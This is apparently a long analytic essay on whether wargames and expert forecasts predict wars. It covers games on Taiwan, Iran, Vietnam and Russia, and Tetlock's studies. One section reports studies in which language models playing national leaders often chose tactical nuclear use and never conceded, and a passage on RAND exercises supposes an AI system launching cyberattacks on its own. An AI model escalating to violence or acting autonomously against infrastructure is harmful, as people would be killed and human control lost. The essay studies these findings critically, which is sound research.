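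However, Russian ground forces greatly outnumbered the defenders in the Baltic games, and even badly trained troops benefit from numbers. The evidence from Ukraine is therefore a reason to expect a slower advance on Tallinn, but not necessarily a failed one.

Games about Taiwan could contain the same kind of error. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so designers have to guess how well its forces would perform. The CSIS invasion game tested weaker Chinese landing forces only in its one optimistic iteration.

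### Older games and their reputations

Wargamers like to quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. Between the wars, students at the US Naval War College had repeatedly played out a war with Japan, and Nimitz said in a 1960 lecture there that, apart from the kamikaze attacks, "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". An essay from the Hoover Institution describes the remark as part of a myth about the games. Their main purpose was to teach, and each year's course ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the plan for war with Japan. The students learned to think about aircraft carriers and submarines, and many later held important commands. But they played the war in so many different ways that some version was bound to resemble the real one.

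Nimitz also remembered the games as more accurate than they were. Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, compared the college's 1936 rules with the battles of 1941–45 and found several errors. For instance, the rules had no equivalent of Japan's Long Lance torpedo because American intelligence had missed it. The torpedo could travel about 20 km, comparable to the range of a cruiser's guns.

Curry reviewed declassified professional games from 1896 onwards and found significant errors throughout. Under British Army rules of 1896, a frontal attack on artillery "should not be considered impracticable", four decades after the Charge of the Light Brigade. In tactical rules from 1976 to 1984, the chance of success for what was apparently the same tank shot ranged from 6% to 96%, so most of those figures were clearly wrong even before any comparison with a real war.

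Curry also argues that before the mid-1970s a Soviet division had only about 250 supply trucks, compared with about 1,500 later, and would have run out of supplies about three days into an attack on Western Europe. The British Army games Curry examined did not cover this problem. Curry reached the claim about Soviet supplies partly by playing a hobby game, and no war tested it, but the Russian army also had supply problems in Ukraine.

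Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly contradicted one of Curry's own verdicts. A 2003 board game about Ukraine assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops and that NATO would commit an equal force at once. In 2020, after the small war in the Donbas, Curry called these assumptions about scale completely wrong. Russia then invaded with roughly as many troops as the game had assumed, though NATO sent none to fight.

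The Japanese navy's wargames before the Battle of Midway in 1942 are famous for giving a warning that an admiral suppressed. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, an official US Navy history, the officer playing the Americans did just what Nimitz later did, with results close to the real ones, and the umpire ruled the move impossible. Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) gives a less tidy account. In the game, bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and the dice gave nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who ran the game, cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*.

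American aircraft did sink both ships a month later, so the game's main result matches the battle. But the land-based B-17 bombers that attacked the carriers, as in the game, missed with every bomb, and dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. Ugaki was right that the dice had overstated the land-based attack. The account of the game also rests on a single witness, the pilot Fuchida Mitsuo, and historians have disproved several of his other recollections.

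Another wargame credited with foresight, the British Army's 1905 game of a German invasion of Belgium, took the invasion as a condition of its scenario, as Halstead points out in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*. The British defence ministry's wargaming handbook credits the game with anticipating Germany's Schlieffen Plan. The game's briefing papers also had Germany entering Belgium several months into the war with only about seven corps, whereas in 1914 it entered at the very start with a much larger force. According to a historian whom Halstead quotes, the game left British planners believing they would have plenty of time, an error that took years to correct.

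The Sigma games on Vietnam have a stronger claim to have predicted a war. The Pentagon ran ten of them between 1962 and 1967, with senior officials among the players. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that despite changes of scenario, rules and players, the games kept showing that American bombing would not make North Vietnam give in and that the war would drag on. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes a game in which the US Army's chief of staff led the team playing North Vietnam and responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. These predictions about the course of the war proved right. The larger study that included the 1964 game also foresaw one of the war's consequences, domestic opposition.

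Admirers of Sigma often cite its dates instead. In the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), Jacob Ganz noted that US Marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965 in the game and on 8 March in reality. This is weaker evidence because some of the players were the officials then deciding whether to escalate, and planners can roughly predict the date of their own next move without knowing how the enemy will respond.

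The finding about bombing also deserves slightly less weight. Kempster reports that the committee behind the 1964 study doubted from the start that bombing would work, so its game was not fully independent evidence. But the result is harder to explain as bias because many of the participants did not want it. Walt Rostow, who ordered the study, became a leading supporter of escalation, and the players included determined advocates of air power such as General Curtis LeMay.

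One problem with Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American exercise, is that people have matched it to more than one war. The after-action report, which the National Security Archive (2024) helped to publicise, describes an enemy that used attacks from commercial ships and other unconventional methods to defeat a simulated US Navy battle group in ten minutes. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command that ran the exercise later acknowledged that it had constrained free play so that the American side would win.

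The designers set the game in Iran but had the enemy behave more like Iraq, as the U.S. Naval Institute (2002) noted at the time. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive sees the game as foreshadowing the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but no American battle group suffered anything similar in that war. A 2026 essay in Just Security linked the game to the new war with Iran. The lesson that weaker enemies will use cheap and unexpected methods fits both wars, but it would also fit most others.

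### Games of a war with Iran

American officials and think tanks had run wargames of a war with Iran for about two decades before the United States attacked the country at the end of February 2026. Former officials told reporters that Pentagon games had repeatedly led to the conclusion that Iran would respond to a major American attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump*, 2026). Within days of the attack, Iran controlled the strait and shipping had stopped.

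This was a correct conditional forecast about the war's course. Some people in power had got it wrong, including Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who said in 2025 that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran. But Pentagon planners had also expected Iran to lay mines in large numbers, which would have stopped its own tankers, so they overstated what closing the strait would cost Iran. Iran instead relied mainly on missiles and drones, which let it threaten other countries' ships while still exporting its own oil, until an American blockade began in April.

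Outsiders can't check how consistent the Pentagon games were, because the games are secret and the former officials described them after the strait had closed. Matisek and Bazilian (2026), in *End of the Uncontested Sea*, write that for decades war games had treated a closure as unlikely. Goldenberg (2026), who took part in Iran games, calls the risk common wisdom among American experts. Both could be right if players thought a closure unlikely in general but likely after a major attack.

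The same forecast had also seemed to fail eight months earlier, in June 2025, when the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites and Iran left the strait open. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who has run several games about Iran, argues that Tehran had little reason to hold back in 2026 because Washington was trying to overthrow its government. This explanation is plausible, but one of Pollack's own games is evidence against it.

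*A Series of Unfortunate Events* (Pollack 2012) describes a one-day simulation at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The American team fired cruise missiles at one Iranian base and promised not to seek regime change. The Iranian team mined the strait anyway, because Iran had threatened to act there so often that doing nothing would look weak. In a similar simulation in 2008, another Iranian team responded by firing missiles at American bases in Kuwait and Qatar. Iran's response in June 2025 resembled the 2008 game, since it fired on an American base in Qatar. Iran's response in 2026 resembled the 2012 game, except for the cause. Like Rubel, Pollack warned that players may use force more readily than real leaders.

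Neither simulation covers how long a closure would last. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, addressed this in a game it ran from December 2006 to March 2007. Carafano, Beach and colleagues (2007), in *If Iran Provokes an Energy Crisis*, wrote the blockade into the scenario and assumed that Iran could shut the strait completely for at most a week. Their economists estimated that oil would peak at $150 a barrel in the worst case, compared with $65 without a crisis. The players then proposed countermeasures, including the use of force. They assumed force would remove half of the obstruction within a month, three quarters within three months and all of it within nine. Under these assumptions, oil peaked at $75 in the model and most of the economic damage disappeared.

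Carafano and colleagues credit the military response with the greatest effect, but the players had assumed it would succeed, and the model only estimated the benefits of that success. In the real war, a little over nine months after the closure began, crossings by ships with their transponders on were at 6% of the pre-war level of about 138 a day, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026).

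The closure looks much less complete when measured in barrels of oil. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) reported in September that Gulf producers kept exporting on tankers with their transponders off. *Strait of Hormuz* (Strategic Energy Map, 2026) cites one tracking firm's estimate that non-Iranian oil flows from the Gulf were at 81% of their pre-war level that month. Yet satellite tracking showed 99% fewer tankers in the week to 11 October than before the war. A game that predicted "closure" would be right by the tanker count and mostly wrong by the oil flows. A chip buyer facing a blockade of Taiwan would care more about deliveries than about the number of visible ships.

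The Heritage game's reputation has depended on when people judged it. When it came out, HuffPost's *Heritage* criticised it as an attempt to reassure policymakers that they could easily manage the fallout from bombing Iran. Kreutzer (2012), in *Blocking Strait of Hormuz*, treated a similar exercise by another firm as confirmation of the Heritage analysis, although two models can agree because they share a mistake. In March 2026, Washington Examiner's *He war gamed an Iranian blockade of the Strait of Hormuz* praised the game's "uncanny foresight". The article relied on the scenario, which the designers had written, and on the worst-case prices, which the players' countermeasures were supposed to prevent. It left out the assumption that the strait would soon reopen.

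### Why the record has no hit rate

Counting the hits and misses above would mostly show which games people remember, not how accurate wargames are. Suppose designers have run 200 games about wars that later happened, and 20 of them matched the war well. If writers retell 80% of the matches but only 5% of the rest, readers will hear about 16 matches and 9 misses. The hit rate will then appear to be 64% when it is actually 10%.

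Selection can also work in the other direction, toward games that were wrong. Curry went looking for errors, and RAND reviewed its Baltic games because the Russian army had done so badly. Nobody knows how the two biases balance because nobody has a list of all the games. Many records are still classified, and others are lost.

Even with a complete list of past wargames, many could not be scored for accuracy. The Naval War College used its games to train officers, so it did not need any one game to come true. Other games predict what will happen under conditions that never occur. American officers ran eight tabletop games to test plans for Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. The counteroffensive failed, and Ukrainian officials blamed the games, which they said were out of date. Halstead notes that wargamers replied that Ukraine did not follow the plan the games had produced. If so, the failure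 is little evidence of what the plan would have achieved. A commander may also change a plan because it failed in a game, and then the war does not show whether the game was right.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, warned at an event on Sigma against judging games by whether they got the future right (Hoover Institution, 2024). That makes sense for a historian who wants to know what officials believed, but it doesn't help a planner who has to decide how much money to stake on a game's main conclusion.

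Published scores of wargame predictions are rare. *Can we wargame our way out of war with Russia?* (Zwarts 2026), a set of slides from January 2026, reports that games played in the first three months of the full-scale war in Ukraine predicted Russian decisions 23%, 55% or 75% of the time, and that senior experts were not the right people to play them. These were matrix games, in which players argue for what should happen next instead of consulting detailed combat tables. The slides don't give the number of decisions predicted or define a correct prediction. If the questions were as easy as whether Russia would keep shelling a city, 75% could be worse than simply guessing that nothing would change.

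### What a fair test would need

The main requirement is that designers register their predictions before the war, in a form that others can score. Each prediction would state its condition, a measurable outcome, a deadline and a probability. A team that had run a blockade game might write, "If China stops nearly all merchant ships from reaching Taiwan for ten weeks, there is a 70% chance that Taiwan's electricity production will fall below half of normal by the end of that time." If the blockade were only partial, the prediction would go unscored instead of being argued over afterwards. Designers of classified games could deposit sealed predictions with an outside body, which would open them after a set number of years.

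The register would have to list every game when it starts, including those whose results later embarrass the sponsor, and use scorers who had not played. For the Marine Corps University game, an independent scorer with a list written in advance would have counted the result for the Ukrainian air force as a clear miss and ignored anything players had only discussed.

The scores would then need a comparison, and the best one is the players' own forecasts, written down before the game and revised after it, because the difference shows what the game added. A second group of similar people could spend the same four days reading and talking without a game. If their forecasts improved as much, the benefit would come from the time and attention, and a planner could get it for less money.

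Wars between large powers are too rare to produce many scores, but a register could draw on smaller conflicts and on individual assumptions. Recent wars have helped to show how many missiles get past a warship's defences, how long an army's supplies last and how soon shipping returns to a dangerous strait. Designers of Taiwan games could publish their estimates for the next smaller conflict now, and a planner could see within a few years whose assumptions hold up.

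## What games reveal about escalation and AI rivalry

Designers of invasion and blockade games mostly want to know how the fighting would go. Other designers study leaders' decisions, such as whether to retaliate after an attack, use nuclear weapons, or race a rival to build advanced AI. These decisions also matter to chip planners, because a clash in the Taiwan Strait would stop exports for long only if leaders let it escalate.

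### Experiments with human players

Some researchers have run games about such decisions as the kind of experiment that Goldblum and Reddie recommend, in which randomly assigned groups play versions of a game that differ in only one feature. Random assignment tends to spread cautious and aggressive players evenly across the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from that feature.

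In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether losing a crew makes that much difference to how a country responds. The 28 players, all with military experience, played American military planners in seven teams. In the scenario, a fictional country shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, and three read that it carried a crew of four, who died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

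All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a small sample, but if three of them would have proposed strikes whichever version they read, the chance that random assignment would give exactly those three the crewed version is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

Unusually for a wargame, a similar real event followed. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) covered the study in January 2019, and that June Iran shot down an American Navy drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of missiles, and President Trump said that a crew on board "would have made a big, big difference". The match is only partial, because the players had taken the role of the planners, and the real planners went further than any drone team in the game. The American military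 had strikes ready, which Trump said he called off ten minutes before launch.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour has seized a border region. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, and some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invades and considers a nuclear first strike.

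| Team's situation | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Nuclear weapons used, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Has the cyber weapon, not vulnerable to one | 41% | 21% |
| Has the cyber weapon, also vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |
| **All teams** | **33%** | **9%** |

All the teams that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, and the probability that all nine would have the cyber weapon by chance is about 1 in 700. The teams that were vulnerable but lacked the cyber weapon used none, and some players explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. Many scholars had instead expected fear to be the main danger, because a state that might lose control of its weapons could be tempted to fire first.

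The overall rate of 9% is much weaker evidence because, like the CSIS count of wins, it depends on how often the researchers ran each version. The rate would have been about 21% if every team had received the cyber weapon and no vulnerability, and about zero if no team had received the weapon. Schneider and colleagues also made the cyber weapon more powerful than any state is likely to have, to study the worst case.

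The difference between conditions is more reliable because many biases affect all the conditions alike. If players are twice as ready as real leaders to use nuclear weapons, the true rates for the first and last groups would be about 10% and 0%, and the cyber weapon would still matter. The comparison is unreliable if players and leaders react differently to the cyber weapon. Players read on a handout that it had a high probability of success, and they had little reason to doubt this. A president would hear the same claim from an agency that might be wrong, and could question the people making it.

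Suppose confidence in such a weapon makes leaders readier to use nuclear weapons, and the game would show this effect 80% of the time. If confidence has no such effect, the game might still show the same pattern 20% of the time because players trust the handout. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which would raise a planner's probability that the effect is real from 30% to about 63%. The percentages in this example are guesses, but no similar argument would turn the 9% into an estimate of how often real crises go nuclear.

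### Do players behave like leaders?

Lin-Greenberg recruited people with military experience because students are unlikely to understand military capabilities and operational risk. Some studies find that experts and ordinary people decide differently, while others find that the gap is smaller than scholars had assumed. Of the players Schneider and colleagues recruited, 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16% were nuclear experts and 71% were American.

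Experience helps most in judging what is feasible. A retired admiral, for example, knows what a convoy escort requires. But retired officials no longer have to answer to voters, a party or the families of the dead, and these pressures may matter more in deciding whether to fire. The players' nationality is also a problem in studying a conflict over Taiwan. Military Times asked whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond to a shootdown as the American players did, and studying more Americans could not answer that.

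Wargame organisers sometimes recruit players who hold office. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a CSIS exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. These players represent Congress better than students would, but in a real crisis the president would make the most urgent decisions.

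A study's format can also change its result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey with an experimental wargame on whether tailored nuclear weapons, which are designed for limited uses, make escalation more likely. They did in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the wargame. Wargame players have more time to think and must interact with other people, which probably makes their answers more realistic, though no real nuclear crisis is available to confirm this.

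Even with perfectly realistic players, wargames would give planners an average over many teams, whereas a real crisis has one leader on each side. Trump's decision to call off a strike on Iran in June 2019 shows how much can depend on one leader.

### Language models as players

Human experts are expensive and hard to schedule, so researchers have begun to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), eight simulated countries, all run by the same model, chose actions over 14 turns while a separate copy of a language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models this way. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their finding that all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear use.

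In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more capable models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

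At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases the program had accidentally replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more escalatory one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear moves rarely worked as threats, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

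GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Claude used these weapons about as often with a deadline as without one, so the effect may be particular to GPT-5.2 and not general to crises.

These rates come from games that always had a winner. Other researchers have tested GPT-5.2 in different situations. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models recommended actions in 151 scenarios written by experts, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models chose the last move of a conflict resembling a board game. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win and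 that the enemy could not retaliate.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real nuclear-armed state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leading a fictional state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leading a fictional state that must win in time | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One final move against a defenceless enemy | 93–100% of runs |

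Part of the gap exists because a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2% chance of using them each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. But that can't explain a rate of 100%, and studies of single decisions by Jensen and colleagues and by Touchent also produced opposite results.

Small changes to a prompt can also change a model's choices. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs. With an added instruction to reason in English, it launched in 93%, and with one to reason in Japanese, 37%. Jensen and colleagues ran each prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, and got the same answer every time for only 43% of their escalation prompts. The rate of nuclear use in such a study therefore depends largely on the prompt, the rules and the model, and is almost no evidence about how often real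 leaders would use nuclear weapons.

### Why thousands of runs don't remove bias

Researchers find language models attractive because they can run them thousands of times. Repeated runs reduce random error, which varies by chance from run to run, but they don't reduce bias that all the runs share.

Suppose real leaders would use nuclear weapons in 5% of crises of a certain kind, but a model playing those leaders does so 30% of the time. The bias is 25 percentage points. For an average over n independent runs,

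expected squared error = bias² + p × (1 − p) / n

where p is the model's own rate, here 0.30. Taking square roots gives the typical size of each error in percentage points:

| Runs | Random error | Shared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 25 | 28.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 25 | 25.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 25 | 25.0 |

A hundredfold increase in runs, from 100 to 10,000, removes less than half a point of the total error. It can also mislead a careless reader, because the 95% confidence interval with 10,000 runs is about 29% to 31%, which looks very precise but is far from 5%.

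In *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated its willingness to order a military intervention from 0 to 100 in 640 situations, 100 times each. The average over all 64,000 runs was 34.9 with a standard deviation of 21.8, so the random error in the average was only 21.8/√64,000, or about 0.09 points. Other models' averages ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap about 400 times the random error. In one of the five scenarios, a nuclear power claims a self-governing island as its own province, and GPT-4o mini's average there was 30.4. A planner would be wrong to read this as a 30% chance that China will invade Taiwan, because the score reflects the habits of one model.

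Using several models helps to the extent that their biases differ. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises and found that the average number of strikes on civilian targets ranged from 0.90 per crisis for Gemini 2.5 to 3.47 for LLaMA 3.1. At least one of those models must be a poor guide to what commanders would do. Agreement between models would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because companies train them on much of the same text and they may share biases. For example, all three of Payne's models made no concessions, though real governments sometimes do.

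The best way to find a shared bias is to have people play the same game as the models. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who advised the American president on a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers then had three OpenAI models each simulate whole teams. They compared how often the human and simulated teams chose each of 21 possible actions, and looked for statistically significant differences.

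GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the researchers found no clear difference, and with 48 human teams they could have missed fairly large differences. The count also treats all actions as equally important. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more willing than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels.

The models were also poor substitutes for a varied group of people. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the results. Simulating a thousand different teams would therefore have been closer to having one team play a thousand times. All three models are now old, and newer ones may play assigned characters much better, but that still needs to be tested against people. Jensen and colleagues had no human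 answers for comparison and recommend collecting some. Payne also argues that such simulations need calibrating against human reasoning.

A close match would still show only that a model behaves like people in a wargame, and the doubts about those people would remain. For now, games played by models are most useful as low-cost preparation. Researchers could use them to find a factor that seems to matter, such as a deadline, and then test it on human teams.

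### Games about AI rivalry

Several groups have run games about competition to build advanced AI. In the longest-running, Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies. A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. In those games, races between the teams were destabilising, cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises changed the direction of play. Players often reached international agreements but then struggled to maintain them. The researchers conclude that good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

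AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, is based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, discussion-based games in which players take roles such as the American president, the head of an AI company or the AI systems themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published it in 2025 as their best guess about the future. The scenario has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which the leading company slows down.

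RAND has run a series of exercises about the "day after" the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Players act as the president's senior security advisers. In one scenario, cyberattacks hit American infrastructure and nobody knows whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own is responsible. RAND reported that the players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed, and urged the government to prepare to analyse such an attack quickly.

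No country has yet won or lost a race to superhuman AI, so nobody can check these games against an outcome as the Marine Corps University team checked its game against the war in Ukraine. The results also depend heavily on the designers' assumptions. If the rules make safety research compete with faster progress for the same budget, and make a disaster more likely when players neglect safety, races in the game will tend to end badly whether or not real ones would. The finding that cooperation is necessary would then have a likelihood ratio near 1. An exercise that begins when AI can already do most research is no evidence about when AI will reach that point.

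The games can still reveal options and failure points that planners had overlooked. Even one that comes up only once is useful, because planners can investigate it without using the game to estimate how likely it is. One of Schneider's teams gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and told them to retaliate even if an enemy attacked only the command network. Officials can check whether real war plans contain such an order. If nobody playing an AI game knows who could order a data centre to shut down, officials can find out whether anyone in the real government does.

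Designers could learn more by turning some of these games into experiments. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and funders to pay for more experimental wargames about how AI influences people who make hard decisions. Researchers could use the same method to test whether China becomes more willing to blockade Taiwan if it believes the United States is about to gain a lasting lead in AI, a question that matters to chip planners. They could give half the teams playing China that belief, tell the other half that the two countries are level, and recruit Chinese security scholars as players where they can. If the first group chose a blockade far more often, a planner would have a reason to raise the estimated risk of one as the American lead grows, although the game could not provide the initial estimate.

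## Expert judgement about war

Wargame designers write the outbreak of war into the scenario, so planners usually turn to experts to judge how likely war is. Specialists on China or military affairs sometimes give a number, but more often they say that an attack is "unlikely" or that the danger is growing. To use such a judgement, a planner needs to know how the expert reached it and how often similar judgements have been right.

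### How experts reach a prediction

Many experts reason from theory. The most common theory about war is that leaders compare the costs and benefits of their options and choose the best one. In its simplest form, a leader attacks if

p × V − C > S

where p is the chance of winning, V is the value of victory, C is the cost of the war and S is the value of what the leader could have without fighting. What matters is the leader's own estimates, which experts can't see, so they use theirs. Suppose an expert puts p at 50%, V at 100 in arbitrary units, C at 60 and S at zero. An attack is then worth −10, and the expert predicts peace. If the leader believes that victory is 90% likely and will cost only 30, the same attack is worth +60.

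Other experts argue from a government's past behaviour. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) quotes an analyst who wrote in 2021 that Russia had been "rather conservative and risk-averse" in using force. Driedger later found that the Russian government had been accepting increasing risks in its military operations since the mid-2000s, a trend nobody had measured before the 2022 invasion.

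Experts may also have sources, such as contacts in government or, for intelligence officers, intercepted messages. But in a closed regime even insiders may know little. Western officials reported that supposedly prominent Russian security advisers were startled to hear what Putin had been telling Western governments.

A leader's own words are an even weaker guide. According to Reuters, Trump says Xi told him that China would not attack Taiwan while Trump is in office, but Beijing has never confirmed this. Xi would have reason to say this whether or not he planned an attack, so the remark has a likelihood ratio close to 1. *Caught off guard?* (Michaels 2024) quotes the German finance minister saying, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, that Putin had "exposed himself as a liar".

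### Tetlock's studies

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known test of expert forecasts. Over almost 20 years, 284 experts answered questions such as whether a government would gain or lose strength at the next election, expressing probabilities by dividing ten points among the possible outcomes. Accounts of the study put the number of forecasts at either about 28,000 or about 82,000, presumably because some writers count questions and others count the three probabilities for each question.

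The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, yet they barely beat a forecaster who gives every outcome a 33% chance, though they did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Neither years of experience nor forecasting within their own field made a difference to their accuracy.

Thinking style did make a difference. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, had worse calibration and discrimination than "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas. After a surprising result, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribes, and hedgehogs by about 19%. If a piece of news should move an expert from 10% to 25%, a typical fox would move to about 19% and a typical hedgehog to about 13%. So if an expert's opinion hardly changes after some news, a planner shouldn't conclude that the news was unimportant.

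Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues agree that the experts in the study struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates. But in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, they reject some writers' conclusion that the study showed experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

They also scored forecasts that had only recently come due. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, plus 40 about whether borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. The table shows their average Brier scores and their recall, which is the share of events that happened that they had rated at 50% or more. The recall figures are calculated from the researchers' counts of right and wrong forecasts, which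 leave out answers of exactly 50%.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear questions, specialists | 0.034 | 74% |
| Nuclear questions, others | 0.057 | 41% |
| Border questions, specialists | 0.097 | 37% |
| Border questions, others | 0.092 | 34% |

Specialists were clearly better at predicting nuclear proliferation, probably because a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that they can recognise. They had no advantage in predicting border changes, which can happen because one leader decides to attack. A war over Taiwan is more like the border questions, which covered both China and Taiwan, where nothing changed, and Russia and Ukraine, where the border did change. Both groups beat a forecaster who always gave the base rate, but they missed about two thirds of the changes.

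These results come from a small study in which only nine people counted as border specialists and participants spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. That scale is too coarse to help planners who disagree about whether the yearly risk of a war over Taiwan is 1% or 4%.

The forecasts also reveal a mistake that matters for factories with a long life. An annual hazard is the probability that an event happens within a year, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard f stays the same, the chance over T years is

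1 − (1 − f)^T

so a 2% annual hazard gives about 18% over ten years. The same formula works for longer periods. Someone who gives a border change a 20% chance in five years should give it about 67% in 25, unless they expect the danger to fade. Most of the forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little as the period grew. A planner who needs a long-range figure may do better to ask an expert for a short-range one and then compound it.

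Good scores from a peaceful period can also mislead. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No such war happened, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had happened, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Similarly, the people with the best record on Taiwan today are those who have always dismissed the danger of war.

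### Experts on decisions in conflicts

In *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether experts can predict what the parties to a conflict will decide. They gave experts and novices disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked them to choose what had happened from a short list. Experts were right in 32% of their 106 forecasts and novices in 29% of their 169, while guessing would have been right 28% of the time. The experts were nevertheless confident, and those with more experience did no better than those with less.

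The conflicts included a takeover bid, a pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over river water, so the study is only a loose guide to war. Disguising the cases also kept experts from using their knowledge of the people involved, which may be the most useful thing a China specialist has to offer.

An earlier result is encouraging for wargames. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared methods on six conflicts and found that people who acted out the parties' roles chose the real decision 64% of the time, against 28% for people who gave their judgement without role-playing. The players did not need to be experts, but they chose from a list that included the real decision, which nobody can guarantee for a future crisis.

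### What scholars expected before two Russian attacks

Polls of international relations scholars can be used to test expert judgement about real wars. From 24 to 27 February 2014, the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary asked 905 of them whether Russian forces would intervene in response to the political crisis in Ukraine. Only 14% said yes. By 28 February Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol, in Crimea.

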